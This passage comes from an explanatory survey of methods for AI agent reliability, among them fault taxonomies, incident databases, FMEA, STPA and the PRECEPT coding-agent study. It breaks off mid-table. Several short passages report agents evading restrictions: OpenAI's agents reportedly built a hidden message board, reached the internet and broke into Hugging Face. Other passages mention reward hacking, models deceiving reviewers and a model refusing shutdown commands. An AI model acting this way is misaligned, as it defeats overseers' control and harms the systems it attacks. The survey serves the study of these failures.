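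The survey is most informative where its results differ from the counts. Faults in logging and monitoring made up only 5 of the 370, yet developers rated them among the most relevant. The GitHub counts reflect the faults that people notice and write down, and people seldom report a missing log by itself, even though it makes other faults harder to find.

Developers also named problems that the classification covers poorly. One said many failures are outputs that look correct but are logically wrong. Others described agents that misread one another's messages, got stuck waiting for a person's approval, or kept calling a service after finishing the task. An output that looks correct may never lead to a GitHub issue, so this gap would probably remain in a larger sample.

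### Measuring agreement between annotators

If two people sort the same failures differently, the count for each type depends on who did the sorting. Researchers usually measure how well sorters agree with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance.

Suppose two annotators read 100 failed runs and decide whether each contains a communication failure. The first says yes for 75 runs and the second for 60, all of them among the first annotator's 75. They agree on 60 yeses and 25 noes, or 85%. If they had given the same numbers of yeses at random, they would have agreed on 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 55%. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that they achieved:

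κ = (0.85 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55) ≈ 0.67

Shah and colleagues had two annotators decide which projects counted as agent software. The first round gave a kappa of only 0.32, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. After the annotators discussed their disagreements and refined the criteria, a second round gave 0.83. Shah and colleagues report no kappa for the 34 fault types, which are much harder to decide, so outsiders cannot tell how repeatable those labels are.

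*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examines systems in which several agents share a task, such as one agent writing a program while another reviews it. The researchers worked from traces, the full records of runs, so they could include failures that nobody had reported. They defined 14 kinds of failure in three groups, and a central concern was whether the people classifying the failures agreed with one another.

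| Group | Share of failures in 1,642 traces | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | An agent ignores its role, repeats steps or does not know when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | An agent withholds information or ignores what another agent told it |
| Checking the result | 23.5% | The system stops too early or checks its work badly |

Human annotators reached a high kappa of 0.88, but on only 15 traces and after refining the definitions together. People who had only the written definitions might agree less.

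An AI model labelled the full collection. In one test, such a model matched the human labels 89% of the time, but its kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.58. Most of the 14 failures are absent from any given trace, so an annotator who usually answers "no" will often be right. The two figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 74% agreement. When the researchers gave the model worked examples, kappa rose to 0.77. The shares in the table therefore include some labelling error and are less precise than their decimal places suggest.

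Annotators who follow the same mistaken definition will agree with each other, so high agreement does not make a label correct. A better test of a classification is whether it helps engineers repair a system.

### Repairs based on the categories

Cemri and colleagues tried this with ChatDev, a system whose agents play the staff of a software company. In some runs, an agent in a junior role ended a discussion before the work was complete. The researchers rewrote the agents' instructions so that only the senior agent could end a discussion. Separately, they changed the order of work so that the program went back for revision until a reviewing agent approved it, up to a maximum number of rounds.

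| Version of ChatDev | Tasks solved, out of 32 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 25.0% |
| New instructions | 11 | 34.4% |
| Repeated review | 13 | 40.6% |

The results are encouraging, but 32 tasks are too few to be conclusive. Even if repeated review solved five more tasks and failed none that had been solved without it, chance would produce a result that one-sided about 6% of the time (2 × 0.5⁵). Repeated review also gives the agents more time to work, which could raise the score by itself. The researchers did not compare their repairs with those of engineers who had read the same traces without the categories. The experiment shows that the categories can lead to reasonable repairs, but most tasks still failed after those repairs.

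The categories are less helpful before a system is built. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that an engineer cannot tell from a design alone which of the 14 failures is most likely. Predicting this would require comparing different designs on the same tasks with the same model. Without such a comparison, an engineer can use the list as a reminder of what to check, but not to decide which check matters most.

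### Categories chosen in advance

Researchers can also start with hazards and write tests for them. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) defines 16 kinds of unsafe behaviour by agents and provides 67 test scenarios for each, 1,072 in all. People wrote seven scenarios of each kind, and an AI model expanded them. In one scenario, a simulated user presses an agent to close a building permit while a fire inspection is outstanding.

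Designed test scenarios can cover a hazard before anyone has reported a failure, unlike a collection of past complaints. But the designers decide how common each hazard is in the tests. The 12 agents tested behaved unsafely in 47.1% of runs on average. Each kind of behaviour counted equally towards that average because each had 67 scenarios. If the designers had split one difficult kind into two, with 67 scenarios each, the average would have risen without any change in the agents. The figure is useful for comparing agents on the same tests, but it does not estimate how often they misbehave in actual use.

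### Public databases of incidents

Most people harmed by an AI system never open an issue on GitHub, but public databases collect such cases from the news. The best known is the AI Incident Database, whose editors define an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. In March 2025 it held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025).

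Anyone can submit a report, and editors review it. Most contributors have submitted only one, while a handful, mainly current or former editors, have submitted hundreds. The collection therefore depends heavily on what journalists cover and what a few people notice. In 2023 the editors began recording companies' official responses, but only 5.8% of new incidents after that had one.

The four entries that eDiscovery Today's *The AI Incident Database* (2026) picked out in June show the kind of failure the database tends to record. All four described harm to members of the public, and each was worded as a report or an allegation. One concerned scammers who reportedly cloned a daughter's voice to stage a fake kidnapping, and another a takeover of well-known Instagram accounts through a support chatbot. A failure inside a company, such as the message board that OpenAI's agents built before the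 break-in at Hugging Face, would stay out of the database until somebody made it public.

The entries also leave out most of what an engineer needs. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) explains that news stories usually lack technical details, and that even the company may have lost its logs or never kept them. Proving that the AI system caused the harm is harder still, because one would have to know what would have happened without the system. One classification applied to the database handles this uncertainty well by marking each technical cause as known or only potential. The labels for faults on GitHub would benefit from the same distinction.

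The number of entries in a database is a poor measure of how often AI systems fail. Suppose a database gains three times as many entries about chatbots this year as last year. If people used chatbots five times as much and journalists were twice as likely to report a failure, the failure rate fell by 70%, since 3 / (5 × 2) = 0.3. Calculating a rate requires the exposure (the amount of use in which failures could have occurred), which news stories almost never give.

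What counts as one incident also varies. Paeth and colleagues describe the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which an algorithm contributed to false fraud accusations against many families. The database treats the scandal as one incident, although one could count each family separately. A popular chatbot can also make the same mistake with thousands of people, and the editors have proposed grouping such repetitions as variants of a known incident.

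The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a similar collection built from news articles and acknowledges that the collection probably covers only a subset of incidents. Such collections can still show that a kind of harm has happened at least once. Richards and colleagues also use them to study how companies and lawmakers react. They found tentative signs that organisations harmed by AI receive fuller responses than individual users do, a question to which news coverage is better suited.

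### Legal duties to report

American law requires the aviation industry to report incidents, as the AI Incident Database's *Initial Collection Methodology* notes, but the duties on AI developers are newer and narrower. The European Union's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents, though not for general-purpose models that a company never markets, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, generally within 15 days. Colorado passed a law in 2024 on reporting algorithmic discrimination but later delayed its start. These laws leave out most near misses and nearly all the everyday faults that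 developers discuss on GitHub, such as failed installations, which injure nobody. Engineers at other companies also learn little from the reports unless the authorities publish them.

### How the types age

Shah and colleagues chose projects that were active in June 2025, and some of the faults they found are specific to that period. AutoGen, a Microsoft framework for building agents, miscounted the tokens used by GPT-4o, and its requests to OpenAI's models failed after an update to OpenAI's software dropped support for a setting AutoGen used. Better models may produce fewer badly formatted outputs, which would reduce format mismatches, the most common root cause. If format mismatches fell by half and nothing else changed, the share of dependency drift would rise from 22% to about 25%. Comparing percentages from different years can therefore make a type of fault seem to be growing when the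 number of cases hasn't changed.

New kinds of system also fail in ways that earlier categories do not cover. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) acknowledges that its categories depend on the models and datasets it used. It allows several labels for one failure because causes interact, which fits the idea of contributing causes better than that of a single root cause. But it examined only runs that ended in a wrong answer. If agents also misunderstand each other in most successful runs, a high count of misunderstandings in the failed runs does little to explain why they failed.

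The break-in at Hugging Face would be hard to place in either of the two main classifications. Among the 14 categories drawn from GitHub, the closest are faults in permissions, coordination and monitoring, but none of them covers agents that work around their restrictions. In Cemri and colleagues' classification, failures between agents mostly involve poor cooperation, such as withholding information or ignoring another agent, whereas OpenAI's agents did the damage by cooperating well.

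## A full reliability programme for AI systems

Engineers can use a list of fault types to decide what to look for, but not to measure how often their own system fails or to check whether a repair worked. Reliability engineers have long had methods for doing both with engines and aircraft parts. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) adapts these methods to AI and combines them in one programme that runs from defining a failure to repairing it in the field.

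A hypothetical agent from *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) helps illustrate the programme. The agent resolves clashes in a user's calendar with three tools, which list events, change an event and send an email. The user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at noon, at the same time as a work meeting. The agent asks whether to move the meeting to 3 p.m., and the user agrees. The agent then emails colleagues about the change and reveals the appointment.

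### What a claim of reliability needs

Pan and colleagues hold that calling a system reliable means little without a failure definition, an operating envelope (the stated conditions of use for which the claim is meant to hold) and documented evidence. For the calendar agent, these might be:

| Precondition | Calendar agent |
|---|---|
| Failure definition | The agent moves a meeting without consent, leaves an attendee uninformed or sends private details to anyone |
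| Operating envelope | Staff at one company, calendars in English, no invitations from outside, one version of the model and of each tool |
| Documented evidence | Results from 20,000 test clashes, and a log of every change and email in actual use |

The definition of failure covers both the result and how the agent reached it. Pan and colleagues count a correct answer as a failure if the reasoning behind it was invalid, and they count a system as successful if it notices that it lacks support for a conclusion and asks a person. The rule about reasoning is hard to apply because, as they acknowledge, a model's written reasoning may not be what produced its answer. Engineers can more easily check which tools the agent used and what it sent.

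An average score is weak evidence of reliability. An agent that succeeds in 90% of test runs might succeed nine times out of ten on every task, or always on nine tasks and never on the tenth. If engineers run each task five times, the share of tasks without a single failure is about 0.9⁵, or 59%, for the erratic agent and 90% for the consistent one. The consistent agent is also easier to make reliable, because its developers can exclude the kind of task it fails from the operating envelope.

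### Four levels of failure

Pan and colleagues divide failures into four levels. All the examples here except the Deloitte report are invented.

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Technical component | A report that Deloitte Australia prepared for the government cited references that did not exist |
| Operational loop | The calendar agent retries a failed change without limit |
| Agent's conduct | The calendar agent cancels a meeting it had no permission to touch |
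| Network and governance | Two employees' agents keep moving the same meeting, and nobody has the job of stopping them |

The operational loop covers whether an agent ran its checks and stopped when it should have, while conduct covers whether people had authorised its actions. A useful rule from Pan and colleagues is to specify an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, but to restrict its permissions like those of an untrusted computer account.

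Adding a second agent to check the first helps less if both run on the same model. If each misses 10% of errors independently, only 1% get past both, but if they miss the same errors, the figure could be close to 10%.

Unlike the classifications drawn from GitHub and from agents' traces, these levels cover break-ins like the one at Hugging Face. Pan and colleagues place such incidents at all four levels, because an agent finds a way onto the internet, continues past the limits of its test, acts on real systems without authority, and exposes weak oversight. The levels are therefore more useful as questions to ask about each incident than as categories for counting incidents, since a serious one may belong in all of them.

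### Failure mode and effects analysis

To find failures before they happen, Pan and colleagues use *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA). Engineers take the parts of a system one at a time and ask how each could fail, why, what would follow, how anyone would notice and what would prevent it. One row for the calendar agent might contain these entries:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Part and function | Email tool: tells attendees that a meeting has moved |
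| Failure mode | The email includes private details of another event |
| Cause | The agent reads the title of every event, and nothing marks a title as private |
| Effect | Colleagues learn about the user's medical treatment |
| Detection | A program compares each outgoing email with the titles of other events |
| Control | Software hides other events from the agent before it writes the email |
| Ranks | Severity 9, occurrence 2, detection 3 |

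Engineers often rank a failure's severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 10, with a high detection rank for failures that are likely to go unnoticed. They multiply the ranks to get a *risk priority number*. For the leak, this is 9 × 2 × 3 = 54. If the agent also sometimes sends the same notice twice, with severity 3, occurrence 6 and detection 3, that minor nuisance scores 54 too and gets the same priority as the serious leak.

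Multiplying ranks is flawed because it treats them as amounts, when they only show an order. Suppose a leak costs $100,000 and happens once in 10,000 calendar changes, while a duplicate notice costs $10 and happens once in 100. Over 10,000 changes, leaks cost $100,000 and duplicates cost $1,000, so leaks are a hundred times worse if both are equally likely to be detected.

A radiotherapy group's *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026) acknowledges that its occurrence and detection scales are highly non-linear but still multiplies the ranks for consistency and convenience. If every step on all three scales multiplied the underlying quantity by the same factor, engineers should add the ranks, which would give 14 for the leak and 12 for the duplicate notice. A simpler safeguard is to review every failure with a severity of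 9 or 10, whatever the product of its ranks.

Pan and colleagues avoid the flaw by leaving out the ranks. Their table lists twelve failure modes with causes, warning signs and controls, but it gives a team no order for working on them. Ranking is also hard when nobody has seen the failure. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives an example in which training teaches a model to deceive its human reviewers. The severity is catastrophic and the occurrence is "low but non-zero", which could mean one in a hundred or one in a billion. That row's high priority comes almost entirely from its severity.

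In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) tried a form of FMEA on an early-stage agent for financial audits. They used it to sort problems that monitoring had already found, with severity levels adapted from an American military standard. Over 220 runs on synthetic documents, fixed rules sent 10,210 minor findings to automatic tracking and the other 243, which were more serious, to people, who therefore had to read only about one finding in 43.

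The experiment doesn't show that the 243 were the right ones. Boston and colleagues had planted errors in some of the documents, but the connections between the agent's processing stages were so faulty that runs with planted errors looked the same as clean runs. They conclude that a team should repair such structural faults before measuring an agent's errors on individual tasks. This conclusion fits the large share of infrastructure faults in Shah and colleagues' GitHub sample.

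### Making rare failures happen sooner

Ordinary testing may take months to produce a rare failure. Makers of physical parts shorten the wait by running the parts hotter, faster or under a heavier load, a method called *accelerated testing*. Pan and colleagues describe three ways to do this with AI. For the calendar agent, engineers could run a year's worth of scheduling clashes in a day, fill the test calendars with medical and disciplinary appointments, or make the email service time out.

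A test that deliberately includes many difficult cases will show a higher failure rate than ordinary use. Suppose a scheduling agent is tested on calendar clashes, half of which involve a sensitive appointment, and it leaks details in 4% of that half. The test shows leaks in 2% of all clashes. If 1% of clashes in ordinary use involve a sensitive appointment, the expected rate is 0.04%, or one in 2,500. Engineers can make this correction only if they know how common the difficult condition is in ordinary use. They rarely know how common hidden instructions from attackers are, and attackers can increase the number whenever they choose.

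Makers of physical parts can often use a known relation between temperature and lifetime to convert the results of accelerated tests into expected lifetimes in normal use. No comparable relation exists for a misleading document or a broken tool, so Pan and colleagues limit accelerated tests to showing how performance declines and whether the system detects the problem, contains it and recovers.

In one example, researchers attacked an image classifier with altered pictures, at strengths set in advance, and retrained it during the experiment. Its accuracy could fall and then recover, which a single score would not have shown. But the classifier had no tools, memory or permissions, so the experiment covers only the component level.

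### Monitoring, repair and expired evidence

After release, monitoring shows whether the test results still hold. Engineers watch for unfamiliar inputs, tool errors, and changes in how often people override the system. Some checks on an agent have to happen before it acts, because some actions, such as leaking an email, can't be undone. Pan and colleagues propose that a separate program, which the agent cannot disable, check each tool call and external message. As the risk rises, the program's response should escalate from extra logging to a pause, a request for human confirmation, a block, and finally complete isolation.

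Failures then go into a *failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system* (FRACAS). Staff record each failure in the same form, with its severity, the system's version and the exposure. They find the cause, correct it, and compare the failure rate before and after the correction. A postmortem usually deals with one notable event, but a FRACAS also collects failures too small to get one. If the failure rate falls as corrections accumulate, engineers call it *reliability growth*.

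Correcting an AI system may mean retraining it, narrowing its permissions or changing its instructions. Pan and colleagues would treat a system's changes to itself in the same way. They would give each change a version number, test it independently and compare failure rates, because a higher score might only reflect reward hacking.

Test evidence describes only the configuration that was tested, so it goes out of date when the configuration changes. For example, if the company that runs the calendar service updates it so that the event list includes private notes as well as titles, the agent will read material that was in none of the tests, even though its model and instructions are the same. Pan and colleagues say that a team should document every change to a model, prompt, tool or workflow and retest the affected parts.

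It is hard to know which parts of a system a change will affect. A caching change Anthropic made in March 2026, for instance, also erased the model's earlier reasoning. A team that changes something every week cannot retest everything, so it needs a map of how the parts influence one another, which failure rates alone don't provide.

### What 479 disengagements show

Pan and colleagues demonstrate the statistical methods on driverless cars, which have public records of both failures and exposure. Companies testing in California must report how far their cars drove and each *disengagement*, when a car leaves autonomous mode. The data cover 479 disengagements by four companies from December 2017 to November 2019.

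Zoox had about seven times as many disengagements per mile as Waymo, although Waymo had more in total (224, compared with 58 for Zoox). The published rates imply that Waymo drove about 2.7 million miles and Zoox about 98,000. Miles are the measure of exposure here. For an AI agent, the equivalent might be hours of work or the number of tool calls.

To look for improvement, Pan and colleagues model the expected number of disengagements in month *t* as

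miles driven × e^(α + β*t*)

where α sets a company's rate at the start and β is its monthly trend. A negative β means that disengagements per mile are falling. The ranges in this table are approximate 95% intervals calculated from their estimates.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | β | Monthly change in rate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −0.021 | −2% | −5% to +1% |
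| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −0.072 | −7% | −9% to −5% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −0.146 | −14% | −20% to −6% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.008 | +1% | −4% to +5% |

Waymo's β looks like steady progress, since a fall of 2.1% a month compounds to about 40% over two years. Its standard error, the uncertainty of the estimate, is 0.011 under the usual Poisson model. That model assumes independent events, so the variance of a monthly count equals its average. Waymo averaged about nine disengagements a month, so if its mileage had been constant, most months should have had between 3 and 15.

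The variance of Waymo's monthly disengagement counts was 2.03 times what the model allows, which statisticians call *overdispersion*. A new route or a change in the fleet could produce several disengagements close together. With this variance, most months would have between about 1 and 18, and a few quiet months near the end could easily look like a trend. The standard error of β grows by a factor of the square root of 2.03, from 0.011 to 0.016. The 95% interval for β then runs from about −0.052 to +0.010, so the data are consistent with both improvement and no change.

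Even with the smaller standard error, the evidence was borderline, because the interval just reached zero. Pan and colleagues recommend continued monitoring instead of claiming progress. Waymo's cars already had the lowest rate, and Cruise and Pony AI improved from higher ones, so the borderline result doesn't mean that Waymo's cars were worse than the others.

Disengagements are also a poor measure of danger. A cautious driver who takes over early adds to the count, even if the car would have been fine, while a driver looking at a phone adds nothing, however badly the car behaves. Correcting for miles and extra variation doesn't solve this problem, because the definition of failure still leaves out the dangerous cases.

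### When every part works as specified

The engineer Nancy Leveson questions a more basic assumption, that preventing failures is enough to make a system safe. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) argues that accidents increasingly come from interactions among parts that each work as designed, like the anti-theft devices on the ferries. Her main example is a Dutch chemical plant that exploded in 2014 even though its protective devices worked as designed.

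The Mars Polar Lander shows how this can happen in software. Leveson and Thomas explain that its software had to shut down the descent engines on landing, which it detected with sensitive sensors in the legs. The sensors gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this, but nobody put it in the software's requirements, perhaps because the software was not supposed to be running then. Other engineers had started it early to spread the load on the processor. The software treated the false signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

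Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, describes the same accident as a control loop. The computer is a controller that receives feedback from the sensors, updates its model of the situation, and issues commands based on that model. In this case, false feedback made the model show the lander on the ground. The computer then issued a command that would have been correct if the lander had landed, but was disastrous because it had not. More reliable engines or a more reliable processor would not have prevented the accident.

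A system can therefore be unreliable but safe, or reliable but unsafe, a distinction made in slides from INCOSE, a society of systems engineers. A calendar agent that stops with an error half the time is unreliable but leaks no private information. One that always sends colleagues a full and accurate explanation of every change is reliable at its task but endangers the user's privacy.

Part of this disagreement is about what "failure" means. Leveson uses the word for a part that doesn't do what its designers intended, but Pan and colleagues also count privacy breaches and unauthorised actions. In one of their examples, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the model presents it as current, and a technician follows it, though no single component seems to have failed. The rest of the disagreement is about whether to start with the parts and work towards the harm, as FMEA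 does, or to start with the harm and work back, as Leveson does.

### STPA on the calendar agent

Leveson's method, *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), has four steps. Doshi and colleagues worked out the losses and requirements for the calendar agent, and the rest of this example is an illustration.

1. Define the losses, hazards and constraints. The user could lose privacy, and attendees could miss a meeting. One hazard is that an email contains details its recipient should not see. Reversing the hazard gives a constraint: emails must not contain such details.
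2. Draw the control structure. The user instructs the agent, and the agent sends commands to the calendar and the email service. Feedback flows the other way, as lists of events and messages to the user. The drawing already reveals two gaps. The event list doesn't show which details are private, and the user never sees the email before it goes out.
3. Identify unsafe control actions. Analysts ask how each command could cause a hazard if the controller gives it, omits it, or gets its timing or duration wrong.
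4. Explain how each unsafe action could happen. The agent might reveal the appointment because it treats the title as an ordinary reason for the change.

For the command to send an email, the third step might produce this table:

| Type | Unsafe action |
|---|---|
| Not given | The agent moves the meeting and tells nobody |
| Given | The email reveals the medical appointment |
| Wrong time | The notice arrives after the meeting should have started |
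| Stopped too soon | The agent tells three of the five attendees |

In this scenario, the calendar lists events correctly, the model writes a helpful explanation, and the email service delivers it. The user gave permission, but only to move the meeting. Asking for confirmation more often would help only if the agent showed the user the text of the email.

Doshi and colleagues turn the requirements into rules that software can enforce. Event details must be kept from people who are not attending, each email must leave out anything its recipient should not see, and every change must lead directly to one email per attendee. Software outside the agent would block forbidden actions, require the emails about changes, let safe actions through and ask the user about doubtful ones.

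Doshi and colleagues checked this design by using a formal model to search every sequence of steps up to a set length. The search quickly found a leak without the rules but none with them, and the agent could still reschedule meetings under the rules. The guarantee depends on correct privacy labels, and today's standard for connecting agents to tools does not require any. The researchers had not yet built the software to enforce the rules in a real agent.

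### Recent uses of STPA on AI

STPA usually takes experts a long time, so Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, used GPT-4o to help analyse a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. The analysis covered 20 kinds of stakeholder and 145 possible losses. The model generated 1,159 hazards, then merged them into 50 under human supervision. Listing the hazards took a few minutes and cost under $2.

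Some of the hazards were useful, such as recommending a trail in dangerous conditions. Others were weak by the standard of Leveson and Thomas' handbook, which defines a hazard as a state of the whole system and suggests having no more than about ten. For example, "System lacks a centralized dashboard" describes a missing tool. Hong and colleagues designed controls for only three of the 50 hazards. The later steps were more valuable, because they showed that the planned dashboard would be useless unless someone was responsible for checking it.

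STPA can also cover the people who supervise a model. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) considers an engineer who can shut down a running model. The engineer might not shut it down when it stops responding, might shut it down while it is working normally, or might wait until it has refused several commands. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) suggests that timing errors could be especially hard to overcome, because AI systems can act much faster than their supervisors. OpenAI's rule that staff have 30 minutes to dismiss a severe alert limits this kind of delay.

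Tools for hazard analysis can have hazards of their own. *Who Analyses the Analyser* (2026) applies STPA to one such AI tool and finds that the tool could leave a model call out of its log, attribute two results to different model versions, or email a report that still has unresolved errors. A team using such a tool would need to check for these problems before trusting its list of hazards.

### What each method misses

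The FMEA row for the calendar agent includes the leak, but that row is easy to write after reading about the leak. The email tool's function is to tell attendees about a change, so an engineer working forwards would probably think first of emails that never arrive or go to the wrong person. An email that explains the change accurately doesn't look like a failure of the tool. STPA makes the leak much easier to find because it starts with the user's privacy.

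FMEA is better than STPA at making engineers examine each part, including mundane ones such as a package that no longer installs. Teams using STPA can miss these faults if they draw the system too broadly. Neither method reliably finds a connection that nobody knows about. For example, an analyst who drew OpenAI's agents as separate workers in June 2026 would have left out the message board they were using to communicate.

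STPA also gives no failure rates. Leveson assesses risk by how well the controls enforce the constraints, rather than by probability. That makes sense for a new design with no record of use. But a company choosing between two versions of an agent needs to know whether one leaks private details once in a hundred emails and the other once in a million. The company can use STPA to decide that it should count leaks, and Pan and colleagues' methods to work out how many emails it needs before it can claim an improvement.

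The evidence that STPA finds more hazards than older methods is weaker than its supporters once suggested. Leveson and Thomas claimed in 2018 that STPA had found everything the older methods found in every comparison, and more, at much lower cost. In 2026, Leveson acknowledged that very few scientific comparisons had been done, and noted that the STPA teams in published ones are often inexperienced, which would make the method look worse than it is. Hong and colleagues describe STPA as labour-intensive, which is hard to reconcile with the claim of lower cost.

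Leveson considers a study of a fertiliser plant the best comparison so far. Experts had analysed the plant before it opened with HAZOP, a method for working out what happens when conditions such as flow or pressure depart from their intended values. They proposed 436 actions but missed the need to cut off a gas supply when one unit shut down, and this omission contributed to a hydrogen fire. A separate team later applied STPA without knowing about the fire. Both methods found ordinary problems such as blocked valves, but the researchers concluded that HAZOP had left important gaps. The study is useful evidence for STPA, but it covers one plant and compares STPA with HAZOP rather than FMEA, so it doesn't show whether STPA or FMEA would find more hazards in an AI agent.

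### What remains a proposal

Pan and colleagues have not run their whole programme on a deployed AI agent. Their three worked examples concern the disengagements, the image classifier and a simulation of how errors spread through a driverless car's perception software. In the simulation, models that treated the modules as independent fitted the data worse, so reliability engineers can measure some of the interactions that concern Leveson. But the researchers injected the errors themselves, and there would be no such errors to track in a system whose parts all work as specified.

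An earlier paper, *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems* (Mishra, Rao and colleagues, 2024), recommended measures such as the mean time between failures and applied its framework to OpenAI's public status data. A service with six failures in 30 days would have a mean of five days between failures. But status data mainly record outages, so a mean calculated from them would not have included the sycophancy episode of April 2025.

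For agents, the main obstacle is the lack of suitable records. Most studies of agents' reliability are preprints based on simulated tasks or faults that the researchers built in. Pan and colleagues call for a shared collection of failures from actual use that records the exposure, the versions of the model and tools, and the permissions in force. Until it exists, they regard controls on an agent's information, memory and actions as good engineering practice with an unmeasured effect on reliability.

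Developers can still start with the parts that need no new data. Pan and colleagues advise them to write down the failure definition, envelope and evidence before giving a system more autonomy, and to keep irreversible actions behind human approval until the controls have worked in the field. A company could also compare the two methods of analysis by having one team apply FMEA to a new agent and another apply STPA before release. After a year, the company would check which team had identified more of the serious failures that occurred.

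## From a finding to a design rule

Engineers who have found the cause of a failure still have to decide how widely the lesson applies. They need to state it broadly enough to help with the next system, but specifically enough that people know how to use it.

### One failure, four responses

After users log in, many websites send them to the page they wanted. The login link often contains that page's address, so an attacker can send someone a link to the real login page with a fake site's address at the end. The victim logs in, lands on a copy of the site and types the password again.

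Suppose a coding agent writes such a login page, and the page checks only that the return address begins with a slash, as addresses within a site usually do. An address that begins with two slashes, such as //evil.com, passes this check, but browsers treat it as a different website, so the attack works. The developers could respond in four ways.

| Response | Wording | What it covers | How to check it |
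|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | In this function, reject addresses that begin with two slashes | One trick on one page | One test |
| Requirement | The login page sends users only to pages on this site | Every trick on one page | A set of attacks on that page |
| Design rule | Wherever a return address comes from the user's request, read it as a browser would, allow only this site and approved ones, and keep ordinary internal links working | Every redirect in every project | Find each redirect and attack it |
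| Principle | Never trust input from outside | Nearly all software | No definite test |

Developers can test the patch in a minute, but it misses /\evil.com, which browsers also treat as a different website. The requirement covers both tricks, but the agent may repeat the mistake on the logout page. The principle covers the logout page and almost everything else, but a reviewer could not say whether the agent had broken it, because the agent did check the address. OpenAI's promise that bad behaviour can block a launch is similarly hard to check until the company says how bad the behaviour must be.

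The design rule is the most useful of the four for later projects because it specifies when it applies, what check the code must pass, and what must keep working. The last part matters because a site that rejected every return address would be safe from this attack but annoying to use.

### How specific the advice should be

*PRECEPT* (Guo, Patir and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off with three coding agents, Codex, Claude Code and Qwen Code. All three ran on the same open model, Qwen3.6, rather than the commercial models people normally use with Codex and Claude Code. Each agent wrote a working but insecure Python program, saw the failing security tests and tried to repair the program. In a new session, it then received another task that invited the same type of vulnerability.

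The agents repaired 85.7% of the programs. On the later tasks, they wrote the same type of vulnerability in 26.7% of runs, compared with 27.5% for agents that had never seen the earlier failure, so making the repair had almost no effect on their later code. The researchers then gave the agents different kinds of advice before the later tasks.

| Advice | Runs with the vulnerability | Clear improvement? |
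|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5% | |
| One-line reminder about security | 25.3% | No |
| All 218 principles from a published guide | 24.2% | No |
| Only the relevant principles | 23.3% | No |
| The relevant principle, rewritten for this class of code | 16.7% | Yes |
| Advice written for this task | 6.9% | Yes |
| Description of the correct repair | 8.1% | Yes |

The guide came from OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security. One of its principles directly addressed the vulnerability in 19 of the 27 later tasks. Ignorance explains only some of the failures, because the agents had been given the right principle and still left out the check.

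Advice written for one task worked best, but someone who already knows the vulnerability has to write it for each task. The agents' own notes had a similar limit. No agent recorded its repair unprompted. When asked for a note, the agents wrote one in 28 of 36 cases, and 13 of those notes described the lesson in terms of the old task's functions or data. The notes cut the vulnerability rate from 36.7% to about 15% on variants of the old problem, but had no clear effect on different problems with the same type of vulnerability.

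These results favour rules for a class of code, at least for this model. But the rewritten principle still left the vulnerability in one of every six runs, so choosing the right level of detail is not enough by itself.

### Four reasons a rule can fail

Guo and colleagues then built a system, also called PRECEPT, in which an agent's failures lead to changes in a library of rules that the agent reads before each task. The library starts with published principles, copied word for word. Revisions can in effect turn these principles into design rules by adding the situation in which a principle applies, the check that the code must pass there, and the behaviour that must remain possible.

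In each round, the agent attempts 507 training tasks. Separate copies of the same model then study the failures and assign each failure one of four diagnoses, which determines what the copies may change.

| Diagnosis | Evidence | Possible change |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | A security test fails, and no rule covers the situation | Add a rule or widen an existing one |
| Unread | The agent did not open the relevant document before it began to edit | Improve the index or move the rule |
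| Misapplied | The agent read the rule, but a security test still fails | Make the check more exact |
| Too strict | The program rejects valid input | State what must remain allowed |

The library's rule on redirects began as a bare statement, and the agent wrote code that redirected users to any address. A later version included a check, but the address //evil.com passed it. This failure counts as "misapplied" under the scheme, although the fault was in the rule's own check. The revision therefore had to change the check, since another rule about redirects would only have made the library longer.

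A model may propose a revision, but ordinary software decides whether to keep it by comparing fresh runs that use the old library with fresh runs that use the new one. The software also rejects a revision if the share of programs that work falls clearly more than 3 points below what the agent achieves with no library. The limit is measured against the agent with no library because if each revision could lose 3 points against the previous version, ten revisions could lose 30.

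A revision can count as an improvement if its estimated gain on one measure is more than half the standard error of that estimate. This standard is low, since a revision with no effect would meet it about 31% of the time by chance. The researchers accept some useless revisions to make faster progress, then test the finished library on tasks not used in training.

| Agent | Programs that work | Programs that work and are secure | Secure share of working programs |
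|---|---|---|---|
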